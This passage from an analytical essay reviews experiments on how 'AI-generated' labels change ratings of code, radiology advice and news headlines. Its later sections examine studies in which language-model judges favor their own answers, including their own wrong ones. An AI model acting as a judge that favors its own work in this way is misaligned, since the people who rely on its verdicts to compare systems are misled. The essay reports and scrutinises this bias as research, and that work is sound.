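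It also matters whether reviewers rate the code or its author. A fair reviewer could rate an author as less competent if an AI system wrote part of the code, even when they know the code is correct. The code is then weaker evidence of the author's skill, just as a good essay is weaker evidence of a student's ability if a tutor helped. Knowing that the code is correct therefore isn't enough to show whether a competence penalty like the one Gai found is bias. Researchers would also need to know how skilled the engineers who use AI are. A lower rating of the code itself is harder to defend this way, because the author's skill affects the code's quality only through what they wrote.

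### More time on labeled code

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to study how an AI label changes the way people read code. They recruited 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations to review four Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code before October 2021, when AI coding assistants were not yet common. The researchers then inserted faults, such as the use of an incorrect variable, that made the code wrong but still let it run.

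In two of the four files, a header attributed one or two passages to a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. Different participants saw the same passages with and without the header. Participants looked longer at labeled passages, especially complex ones. For one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds of viewing time, or 60%.

Participants did not appear to read the labeled code in more detail, although many said they had reviewed it more thoroughly. The researchers measured how far participants' eyes jumped between stops, since short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label made almost no difference to the length of these jumps.

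Longer reading might have helped participants find more bugs, but Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many they found. The researchers had also told participants that nobody would assess their performance, which may have reduced how hard they looked for bugs.

Factors other than suspicion could also explain the extra time. The header included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some went back and forth between the two to check whether they matched. The researchers also highlighted the labeled passages on the screen. To isolate the effect of the source label, an experiment should give every copy the same description and highlighting and change only the name of the source.

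Twelve participants also said that they judged labeled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected few logical errors and focused on readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. The label could therefore help some reviewers find a logical bug and distract others from it, so an average over both groups might show no change.

### Repairing code from Copilot

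Tang and colleagues did measure how well people found and fixed bugs, in a small laboratory study using an earlier generation of Copilot. Their 28 participants, mostly students, had to check and repair Copilot's code in three Java projects. The code contained 12 known bugs because the researchers had chosen prompts that would lead Copilot to make particular mistakes, such as giving a lion feathers in a zoo program.

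The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the others nothing about its source. The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs on average, and the other group fixed 44.6% (p = 0.042). The informed group did better on eight of the 12 bugs, equally well on three and worse on one.

The informed group also reported more effort and spent about 254 seconds per task with their eyes fixed on particular points, compared with 207 seconds for the uninformed group. They seemed to search through the code more and use Copilot more often in their repairs, though these differences could be due to chance.

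*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI coding systems, treats this study as its strong evidence for labeling AI code. That is optimistic for a result that barely reached significance with 14 people per group. Some of the improvement may have come from using Copilot more rather than from checking the code more carefully. Three of the 14 uninformed participants also realized that an AI system had written the code, so the comparison was not fully blind.

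Like the trials at medical journals, the study had no version without bugs, so informed participants might have been just as quick to rewrite code that worked. Several participants said they had thrown out whole blocks of Copilot's code and started again, which is wasteful unless the block is wrong.

### Bugs found and points lost

A score alone doesn't show whether a label prompted useful checking. Suppose reviewers give a clean snippet 7 out of 10. When the snippet has a bug, those who find it give 4 and those who miss it give 7. Without a label, 40% find the bug, so the flawed copy averages 5.8. An AI label could reduce that average to 4.9 in either of these ways:

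| Condition | Reviewers who find the bug | Flawed copy | Clean version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 40% | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| AI label prompts checking | 70% | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| AI label only lowers ratings | 40% | 4.9 | 6.1 |

D0 is −0.9 whether the label prompts reviewers to check for bugs or merely lowers their ratings, but they find more bugs only in the first case. In the second, correct code still loses 0.9 points.

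A real label might both help reviewers find the bug and make them score more harshly. If it raised the share who find the bug from 40% to 50%, the extra detection would lower the flawed copy's score by 0.1 × 3, or 0.3 points. The remaining 0.6 points would come from harsher scoring. Experimenters can check this calculation against the clean version, which should also lose about 0.6 points if reviewers are harsher to all AI-labeled code.

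Measuring harshness by comparing only the reviewers who missed the bug, with and without the label, can mislead even when the label was assigned at random. If the label makes careful reviewers find the bug, those who still miss it will be a less careful group than those who miss it without the label. They may also be more generous, which would hide some of the harshness.

The average score can also stay the same when checking changes. Suppose the label raises detection from 40% to 50%, but reviewers take off only 2.4 points for a bug instead of 3, perhaps because they blame the AI system rather than the author. The average stays at 5.8. Something like this could have happened at Microsoft. Butler and colleagues counted comments but did not report how many identified a seeded bug, so the unchanged ratings do not show that engineers checked AI-labeled code and other code equally well. Some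 engineers had left no comments even on snippets with bugs, and partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one.

False alarms, meaning reports of bugs that aren't there, are easier to identify in code than in a manuscript. If a reviewer claims that a function crashes on an empty list, the experimenter can run it with one to check.

When a label covers only part of a file, the count of bugs found should include those in the unlabeled part. If reviewers have ten minutes per file, they may take the extra 15 seconds for a labeled passage from the code around it, so they could find more bugs in the AI passages but fewer overall. Labeling the whole pull request avoids drawing attention to one passage, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a single request may mix human code, AI code, AI-written tests and later human repairs.

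The guide recommends judging a label by how reviewers behave and what they fix, not just by how many changes carry it. It also warns that reviewers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change. An experiment that labels half its snippets could therefore overestimate how much the label would make reviewers check code in a project where AI helps with almost everything.

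## AI labels on correct and incorrect medical advice and news headlines

Among researchers who studied code review, only Singh and colleagues reported how a label affected correct and flawed work separately. Researchers in medicine and political science have tested AI labels on correct and incorrect diagnostic advice and on true and false headlines. Their experiments allow estimates of both conditional label gaps, D1 for correct items and D0 for flawed ones.

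### Diagnostic advice for chest X-rays

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients. Each case had a chest X-ray, a short history, and advice that gave findings and a suggested diagnosis. Every physician received accurate advice in six cases and inaccurate advice in two, assigned at random. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist.

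After each case, physicians answered four questions on a scale of 1 to 7: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. The researchers combined the answers into a quality rating. Their regressions gave these coefficients, with standard errors in brackets:

| Term in the regression | Radiologists | Other physicians |
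|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the advice | −1.00 (0.12) | −0.40 (0.12) |
| Source of the advice | 0.53 (0.15) | 0.22 (0.16) |
| Accuracy × source | −0.15 (0.17) | −0.12 (0.17) |

Radiologists rated advice with the human label higher, but the meaning of the 0.53 depends on how the researchers coded accuracy. If they coded accurate advice as 0 and inaccurate advice as 1, 0.53 is the gap for accurate advice alone. If they used −½ and ½, it is the average of the gaps for accurate and inaccurate advice.

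Gaube and colleagues do not state how they coded the variables, but their results suggest 0 and 1. The accuracy coefficient is negative even though physicians preferred accurate advice, so inaccurate advice must have the higher code. With 0 and 1, the accuracy coefficient describes only physicians who saw one of the labels, and the interaction is the difference in the effect of accuracy between the two label groups. The interaction's standard error should then be about √2 times that of the accuracy coefficient, and 0.12 × √2 is 0.17, as in the table. With −½ and ½, it would be twice as large, or 0.24.

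On this reading, the AI label lowered radiologists' ratings by 0.53 points for accurate advice (D1 = −0.53) and by 0.38 points (0.53 − 0.15) for inaccurate advice (D0 = −0.38). These differences are relative to the human label because no physician saw unlabeled advice. For the other physicians, D1 is −0.22, which could be due to chance (p = 0.165), and D0 is −0.10.

Both labels described the source's diagnostic record as "on par with experts in the field", and the advice was wrong equally often under each. A reviewer with accurate beliefs would therefore have had no reason to rate the AI advice lower. But the radiologists had never heard of CHEST-AI and may have doubted the claim about its record. Two of the four questions were also about the source rather than the findings, so a radiologist could have given a lower rating without finding fault in the advice.

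### Two inaccurate cases per physician

The interaction for radiologists was not significant (p = 0.368, 95% CI about −0.48 to 0.18), but this is weak evidence that the AI label lowered ratings equally for accurate and inaccurate advice. If the gap for accurate advice is exactly 0.53, the gap for inaccurate advice could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.71. The label might have lowered ratings almost only for accurate advice, or lowered them more for inaccurate advice. With a standard error of 0.17, the two gaps would have had to differ by nearly half a point for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

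Part of the uncertainty comes from having only two inaccurate cases per physician. But splitting the eight cases evenly would have reduced the standard error by at most 13%. Physicians also differed greatly in how they handled bad advice, with 28% of radiologists rejecting both inaccurate diagnoses and another 28% accepting both. Recruiting more physicians would have helped more than changing the mix of cases. Gaube and colleagues chose the mix because any system a hospital actually used would be right more often than wrong.

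### Diagnoses that did not follow the ratings

Physicians also had to accept the suggested diagnosis, accept it with a slight modification, or reject it and name another. The researchers counted it as correct to accept accurate advice or to reject inaccurate advice, even if the diagnosis the physician named instead was also wrong. The measure therefore shows whether physicians relied on the advice when they should have.

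The AI label had no detectable effect on this measure for either group. Radiologists rated AI advice lower but seem to have followed it about as often. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists thought.

However, the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. For one kind of advice, radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.4 times as high under one label as under the other, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 2.2. An odds ratio at the upper end of that interval would raise a success rate of 50% to 69%. Readers cannot tell from the published table which label did better, because the accuracy coefficient in this regression has the opposite sign from the one for ratings, and the researchers seem to have changed some of the coding.

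### When all the advice was correct

Two years later, the team repeated the experiment with 223 physicians and gave them only correct advice (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*). The labels were the same, but some X-rays now had arrows showing what the diagnosis was based on. The AI label raised the quality rating by 0.02 points among radiologists and lowered it by 0.04 among the other physicians, and neither change was significant. According to the abstract, physicians rated AI advice higher, but these results do not support that.

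The penalty on correct AI advice had disappeared. For correct advice without arrows, the mean ratings in the two experiments were:

| Experiment | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, with some incorrect advice | 5.28 | 4.96 |
| 2023, with only correct advice | 5.26 | 5.28 |

Gaube and colleagues suggest that physicians in the earlier experiment had seen the AI make mistakes, and that people forgive an AI less readily than a person. The comparison is not randomized, because the experiments used different physicians at different times. But the 2021 experiment showed cases in random order and its data are public, so anyone could check whether ratings of correct AI advice fell after a physician's first case with inaccurate advice.

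If the explanation is right, a reviewer who finds a planted error in one AI-labeled manuscript may mark down the next one, even if it is correct. Experimenters can avoid this effect by giving each reviewer a single manuscript, or measure it by varying whether the flawed manuscript comes first.

A physician who loses more trust in the AI than in radiologists after the same mistakes is not necessarily prejudiced, because the physician may have had less evidence about the AI to begin with. Suppose the physician expects both to be right 90% of the time, but bases this on the equivalent of 100 past cases for radiologists and only 10 for the AI. After seeing six correct and two incorrect diagnoses from each, the physician should lower the estimate to 89% for radiologists (96 of 108) and 83% for the AI (15 of 18).

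### True and false headlines

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 participants in total. In the first, Americans saw 16 news headlines with pictures. Eight were true stories from mainstream outlets, and eight were false stories from fact-checking websites. Half the headlines of each kind were the originals, and ChatGPT wrote the other half from the same articles. Some participants rated each headline from 1 ("certainly false") to 6 ("certainly true"), and the others rated how likely they were to share it, also from 1 to 6.

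Participants saw no labels, AI labels on some or all of the AI-written headlines, AI labels on a mixture of AI-written and human-written headlines, or "false" labels on the false headlines. The unlabeled group supplies blind scores, which Gaube's experiment lacked. Compared with that group, the labels had these effects on accuracy and sharing ratings combined:

| Label | Headlines that carried it | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
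|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | All AI-written headlines | −0.17 | −0.29 to −0.04 |
| AI-generated | Half of the human-written headlines | −0.18 | −0.31 to −0.06 |
| False | All false headlines | −0.56 | −0.70 to −0.42 |

Altay and Gilardi report that the label had effects of similar size on true and false AI-written headlines, so D1 and D0 are both roughly −0.17. For human-written headlines mislabeled as AI, the effect tended to be stronger among true ones. Readers seem to have become a little more doubtful of every labeled headline rather than using the label to pick out false ones. The effect was small compared with the 1.32-point difference in accuracy ratings between unlabeled true headlines and the lower-rated false ones.

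The unlabeled group also rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals. Labeling ChatGPT's headlines as AI-generated lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points. Comparing labeled AI headlines with unlabeled human ones would therefore have shown almost no difference and hidden the penalty, much as using only truthful labels would have in Festor and colleagues' study of relationship advice.

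Altay and Gilardi estimate that the "false" label had more than three times the effect of the AI label (9.33 percentage points of the scale, compared with 2.66). Readers evidently did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false". They did not fully believe the "false" label either, since anyone who did would have given the headline the lowest accuracy rating, and the average drop was only 0.58 points. Weak effects from an AI label may therefore partly reflect readers discounting labels of any kind.

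An AI penalty can also be larger when people compare sources. According to Altay and Gilardi, Longoni and colleagues (2022) found that an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of human-written headlines by 1.9 percentage points when each participant saw only one kind of label, and by 3.63 points when participants saw both human and AI labels. Gaube and colleagues gave each physician only one source because they worried that seeing both would lead physicians to adjust their ratings to fit their attitudes toward AI.

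### What readers think "AI-generated" means

In the second experiment, which had about 3,000 American and British participants, Altay and Gilardi gave three groups different definitions of "AI-generated." In the first definition, a journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style. In the second, AI wrote a first draft from sources the journalist provided. In the third, AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article. A fourth group saw the label without a definition.

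Compared with no label, the label lowered ratings by 0.10 points when it had no definition and by 0.08 points when the definition described full automation. It had no significant effect when the definition said AI had only polished the text or written a draft. Readers therefore seem to have assumed that AI had done everything. When asked directly, they agreed most strongly that the label meant AI had written the whole article.

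Some of the penalty may thus come from readers misunderstanding how the work was produced, even if they judge the reliability of fully automated news correctly. Labels on research papers should specify whether AI edited the prose, wrote the analysis code or ran the whole study, because each may warrant a different reduction in trust. Such labels might not remove every penalty, since Schilke and Reimann found that people lost trust in a person or firm even when AI had only proofread the work.

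The unlabeled group in the second experiment was also less blind to the source than the one in the first. Altay and Gilardi told all participants that any AI-generated headlines would be labeled, so those who saw no labels had reason to think that people had written every headline. Their ratings are therefore closer to scores under a human label.

### Similar experiments with other results

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested labels on images in a survey of 1,354 people, who judged true and false claims in news posts with either human-made or AI-generated images. Labels on AI images reduced belief in false claims, but they also made people more hesitant to believe true ones, even though an AI-generated image can accompany a true claim.

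The labels also made participants more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, perhaps because a missing label seemed reassuring. Altay and Gilardi looked for this effect among headlines and did not find it. If some papers in a batch have AI labels, research reviewers may still infer that people wrote the rest, so blind scores should come from reviewers who see no labels at all.

Some experiments of this kind find a penalty, but one by Li and Yang, described by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found that AI labels had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share. The experiment put the labels on accurate and inaccurate articles, some for profit and others not.

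### Ratings and reliance

People often expect an AI label to affect them. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, 62% of participants thought that the labels would make headlines seem less true, and 60% thought that they would be less willing to share them. The measured effects were small, and the effect on what people would do with a headline or a diagnosis was often too small to detect:

| Experiment | Effect of the AI label on ratings | Effect on what people did or would do |
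|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues (2021), radiologists | −0.53 for accurate advice, −0.38 for inaccurate advice | None detected on diagnoses |
| Gaube and colleagues (2023), all physicians | None detected | Accepted correct advice more often |
| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | −0.21 on accuracy | −0.12 on willingness to share, possibly due to chance |

In the 2023 experiment, when advice came without arrows, the odds that a physician accepted the correct diagnosis were about twice as high under the AI label (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6), although the ratings hardly changed.

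The news headline results are weaker evidence of a gap between ratings and actions. The labels' effects on accuracy ratings and willingness to share did not differ significantly. Willingness to share was also low, averaging 2.29 out of 6, which left less room for a label to reduce it. Participants said they were slightly more willing to share false headlines than true ones, so willingness to share is a poor measure of what they believed.

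In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI labels make messages less persuasive. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The message was about equally persuasive whether participants thought an AI model wrote it, thought a human expert wrote it, or saw no label. The experiment did not compare correct and incorrect messages, but it suggests that a message can persuade people even when they know AI wrote it.

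A lower rating changes a decision only if it crosses the person's threshold for choosing differently. Rejecting a diagnosis also takes effort, because the physician has to find a better one. Physicians often follow even bad advice. *AI influences diagnostic decisions*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment in which physicians' diagnoses were right 85% to 93% of the time when AI advice was correct, but only 24% to 26% when it was incorrect.

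In research review, though, the rating is often part of the decision. If a conference ranks papers by average score, a half-point drop can get a paper rejected even if every reviewer would rely on its result. Experimenters could ask reviewers both to score a paper and to bet money on whether its main result will replicate. If the AI label lowers the scores but not the bets, doubts about correctness are probably not the main reason for the lower scores.

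### From X-rays and headlines to research papers

The radiologists resemble research reviewers more than the headline readers do, because they were experts judging a specific claim in their own field. But they could examine the X-ray, whereas many reviewers never see the data behind a paper, so a larger discount might be justified in research review. The headline readers had even less to check, and most were not experts.

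These participants also worked quickly. The physicians' task was meant to take 10 to 15 minutes for all eight cases, and people in the headline experiments typically finished in six minutes. A reviewer who spends hours on a paper finds many other reasons to like or dislike it, which could weaken the label's effect. The reviewer also has time to check the analysis more closely if suspicious, which could make the label more useful for finding errors.

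The flaws are different too. A false headline or a wrong diagnosis is wrong in its central claim, while a flawed paper may contain one bad step among many sound ones. Reviewers also score papers on originality and importance. D0 for headlines and diagnoses is therefore a poor guide to how an AI label would affect a flawed paper's score.

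## Language models judging their own answers against an answer key

The physicians and headline readers learned the source of each item from a label. When a language model judges its own text, the source can affect the verdict without a label, because the text carries traces of the model that wrote it, such as phrases it often uses or a habit of numbering every step. AI developers often use language models as judges to compare answers from competing systems, and several studies have found that these judges favor their own answers. As with higher scores for human work, this *self-preference* may occur because of the answer's source or because the answer is better.

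Mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming exercises help separate these explanations because they come with an answer key. A program can easily check thousands of answers, so researchers can look at a judge's verdicts on correct and wrong answers separately.

### Pairs with exactly one correct answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families as judges. Each judge answered a set of questions, then compared each of its answers with another model's answer to the same question. The seven other models ranged from the very small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The questions came from the standard tests MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU (1,000 of its multiple-choice questions about factual knowledge) and MBPP+ (short Python programming tasks).

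The judge saw the question and two anonymous answers, and replied with a single letter indicating the better answer or a tie. Models often favor whichever answer comes first, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders. If the judge picked a different winner in each order, they counted the result as a tie.

When both answers are correct, or both are wrong, a preference may come down to style. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs with exactly one correct answer, and computed two measures from them:

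legitimate share = (times the judge chose its own answer and was right) ÷ (times it chose its own answer)

harmful rate = (times the judge chose its own answer and was wrong) ÷ (times its own answer was wrong)

They computed each measure separately for the seven opponents and then averaged. These are the results for the largest Qwen judge and the newest Llama judge:

| Test | Qwen2.5-72B, legitimate share | Qwen2.5-72B, harmful rate | Llama-3.3-70B, legitimate share | Llama-3.3-70B, harmful rate |
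|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 97.3% | 86.2% | 96.6% | 34.3% |
| MMLU | 84.1% | 73.5% | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| MBPP+ | 85.1% | 62.7% | 81.0% | 44.1% |

On MATH500, over 96% of Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference was legitimate (the paper's text gives 96.57%, slightly less than the figure in its full table). But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it chose its own answer 86% of the time.

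### How both figures can be true

The two percentages have different denominators. Chen and colleagues did not publish the counts behind them, but these invented ones give nearly the same result:

| | Judge chose its own answer | Judge chose the other answer or a tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer correct | 340 | 20 | 360 |
| Own answer wrong | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Total | 352 | 22 | 374 |

The judge chose its own answer 352 times, and that answer was correct in 340 of those cases, so the legitimate share is 96.6%. Its own answer was wrong 14 times, and it chose that answer in 12 of them, so the harmful rate is 86%. A strong model makes few mistakes that its opponents avoid, so even a judge that nearly always chooses its own wrong answers can have a high legitimate share.

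The legitimate share is poor evidence of good judgment. A judge that flipped a coin would choose its own answer in about 180 of the 360 pairs where that answer was correct and 7 of the 14 where it was wrong, for a legitimate share of 96.3%. A judge that always chose its own answer would have the same share. Like the composition effect, the figure mostly reflects how often the model answers correctly. It is more informative to compare how often the judge chooses its own answer when that answer is correct (94% in the example) and when it is wrong (86%).

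The judge in the example chooses its own answer in 352 pairs, slightly fewer than the 360 in which it should. An experimenter who compared only these totals would find no self-preference.

A harmful rate of 86% can also be reasonable. If the judge cannot tell which answer is correct, and its own answer is correct in 96% of such pairs, it will be right most often by always choosing its own, which would make its harmful rate 100%. This is the counterpart of the warranted discount, since accurate beliefs about error rates lead the judge to trust a reliable source even when that source is wrong. The judge can behave this way without recognizing its own writing, as long as it arrives at the same answer again.

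The 86% is also less certain than it looks, because it is an average that gives every opponent equal weight. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against five of the opponents, but only 53.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. Weak models rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so most of the relevant cases probably came from the two stronger opponents. Pooling all the cases would probably have given a figure much closer to one half.

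Among the 11 judges, those that solved more problems tended to have higher harmful rates, especially on MATH500 and MMLU. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that more capable models are more confident in their own answers, even wrong ones. But capable models fail mainly on hard problems, whose answers are also harder to judge.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge that cannot solve a problem may favor any wrong answer to it, whoever wrote it. If a judge misreads a geometry problem, it may rate another model's solution as highly as its own when both contain the same misreading. The harmful rate includes all such errors, so it measures poor judgment as well as self-preference.

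To separate them, Roytburg and colleagues take a problem that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right. They record the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over the correct one. They then replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from another model, keep the same correct answer as the opponent, and record the probability again. The self-preference is

P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)

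averaged over problems. If several other models also failed the problem, the researchers average over their answers. In the earlier notation, this is D0, the gap among flawed items, with another source's flawed work as the comparison.

They applied this control to the experiments of four earlier studies, including Chen's. The results for the same two judges were as follows, with the middle column calculated from the other two:

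| Judge and test | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MBPP+ | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MBPP+ | 38.7% | 29.7% | 9.0 |

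Qwen2.5-72B's figure for MATH500 starts at 54.1% instead of 86% partly because Roytburg and colleagues average the judge's voting probabilities, whereas Chen and colleagues counted final verdicts. The judge also gave other models' wrong answers a 34.1% chance, so most of the 54.1% is unrelated to whose answer it was. The remaining 20 points are statistically significant but come from only 20 wrong answers. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 30 points.

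### How much self-preference disappears

Roytburg and colleagues sum up their results with two figures, 51% and 89.6%, but describe them differently in the abstract and the introduction. According to the abstract, 51% of "examples" remain statistically significant, and the wording seems to suggest that these account for 89.6% of all self-preference. The introduction instead attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty.

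The results table supports the introduction. It lists 54 combinations of a judge and a task, and in 28 of them (52%) the judge still significantly preferred its own wrong answers after the control. The 51% therefore appears to be the share of experiments in which some self-preference survives. The 89.6% is the average share of the originally measured self-preference that disappears. Averaging the reductions in the table gives exactly 89.6% if the four combinations that involve news summaries are left out. The paper's conclusion also puts the remaining self-preference at 10.4%.

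In 21 of the 54 combinations, the difference was zero or negative, meaning that the judge favored other models' wrong answers at least as much as its own. A negative difference counts as a reduction of more than 100% and pulls the average up, so a typical judge does not necessarily keep only a tenth of its self-preference. In the 28 combinations that stayed significant, the average reduction was 75%, leaving about a quarter of the measured self-preference.

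The control also changed which tasks and judges showed the most self-preference. With the control, seven of the 11 judges were at or below zero on MATH500 according to the table (the text gives five), while seven still showed significant self-preference on MMLU. Qwen2.5-72B went from one of the lowest figures on programming tasks to the highest.

The control also weakens the evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that rates of harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned before giving a verdict. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 56.9% to 19.3%. Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results when they let judges reason and applied their control. Llama-3.3-70B's self-preference on MMLU was 9.7 points with reasoning and 23.3 without, but Qwen2.5-14B's on MATH500 was 18.4 points with reasoning and −2.8 without. These comparisons are rough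 because the analyses with and without reasoning used different numbers of wrong answers. Still, a judge that reasons may be more accurate and yet continue to favor its own wrong answers over those of other models.

### What counts as an equally wrong answer

One wrong answer can be more convincing than another. Qwen2.5-72B might make a subtle slip on the last line of a proof, while a much weaker model writes nonsense from the start. Even a judge with no self-preference would be more likely to vote for the proof with the subtle slip.

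Favoring one's own text is also different from agreeing with one's own conclusion. Suppose the judge wrongly concludes that the answer is 12 when it is 15. It will tend to favor any solution that ends in 12, whoever wrote it. If its own solution ends in 12 and the other model's ends in 9, it will tend to favor its own for that reason, although both are wrong.

Roytburg and colleagues tried two stricter controls that address these problems. One used only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge, so that just the explanation differed. The other used only answers from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table shows the results for the three judges whose average self-preference across MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+ was clearly above zero, in percentage points with standard errors in brackets:

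| Judge | Any wrong answer | Same wrong answer | Wrong answers from the two most similar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (2.5) | 7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 11.8 (2.4) | 3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 13.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (3.2) |

All three judges still favored their own solution when the substitute reached the same wrong answer, so agreement with their own conclusion does not fully explain the preference. With substitutes from similar models, the preference shrank for all three, and only Qwen2.5-72B's stayed about two standard errors above zero. Part of the preference that remains under the main control may therefore come from comparing strong models' mistakes with weaker models' mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues consider the three versions consistent with one another, which is fair for the overall pattern, but the size of the effect for a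 given judge depends a good deal on the choice of substitutes.

Summaries and translations have no answer key, so the researchers relied on other language models to decide which text was worse. In the news summary experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo appeared to prefer other models' supposedly worse summaries to their own by about 20 points. That could be a bias against their own work, but the other models' summaries may have been better.

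The same reasoning applies to human reviewers. Suppose reviewers accept 60% of flawed papers by famous authors and 55% of equally flawed papers by unknown authors. Most of the problem is then that they miss errors, not that they favor famous authors. A high acceptance rate for flawed papers from one source is evidence of source bias only when compared with the rate for equally flawed papers from another source. Planted errors make this comparison easy, because experimenters can put either name on the same flawed manuscript. With errors that occurred naturally, they have to match papers by how serious and how visible their flaws are.

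An AI reviewer's blind spots can do harm even when they aren't source bias. If the reviewer overlooks the same bugs it tends to write, it will let through flawed papers written by the same model, even if it would also miss those bugs in another model's papers. A venue could reduce this risk by having a different model review the work, but the matched-answer control would not show that this was needed.

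### Newer models

The models in both studies (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o) date from 2024 or earlier, and later models solve most of the MATH500 problems that the older ones got wrong. Researchers have since tested newer judges, though mostly without a control as strict as Roytburg's.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Judges predicted whether a program would pass a particular test from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. For the tests that each program failed, the researchers measured how often the judge wrongly said "pass". They then divided the judge's rate for its own programs by its average rate for programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

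The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5 (95% confidence interval 17 to 25). GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it rarely passed another model's failures. Dividing by such a small rate can make the ratio very large. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models' would have a ratio of 20.

GPT-5's failures are also likely to be harder to spot than those of a small model, whose program may not run. Pombal and colleagues say self-preference persists when they control for difficulty and judge quality, but this ratio pools all of a model's failures instead of comparing failures on the same test. Part of the ratio of 20 could therefore be due to the effect Roytburg and colleagues found in the older experiments. On IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as "no commas", GPT-5's ratio was 1.5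 and could be due to chance.

Newer judges also make many mistakes that may have nothing to do with the source. In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.4, planned sequences of calls to software tools, such as looking up a contract and then sending a reminder. A program scored each plan from 0 to 1 against a verified solution, and six language models, again including GPT-5.4, scored the same plans. On the hardest requests, when the judges could not see the solution, each judge's agreement with the program was only 77% to 82%. To find out whether GPT-5.4 favors its own plans, researchers would have to compare its errors in scoring its own flawed plans with its errors in scoring equally flawed plans from other models.

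There is strong evidence that the newest models prefer their own answers, but no answer key shows when that preference is justified. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, to answer 620 clinical questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank it received from the other seven. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

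Because every judge rates the same answer, a model doesn't appear to favor itself merely because it writes good answers. But the comparison treats the other judges as the standard, and they may be wrong. If GPT-5.6 Sol correctly mentions a rare drug interaction that the other models don't know about, it will justifiably rank its answer higher than they do. The result also depends on whether the judges rank or score the answers. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than outside judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, probably because it scores every answer strictly.

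*GAUGE* (2026) has a similar limitation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored the same AI agents on a seven-point scale. Opus gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for agents built on Claude models than for other agents. Opus may have scored the Claude-based agents too high, or GPT-5.5 may have scored them too low.

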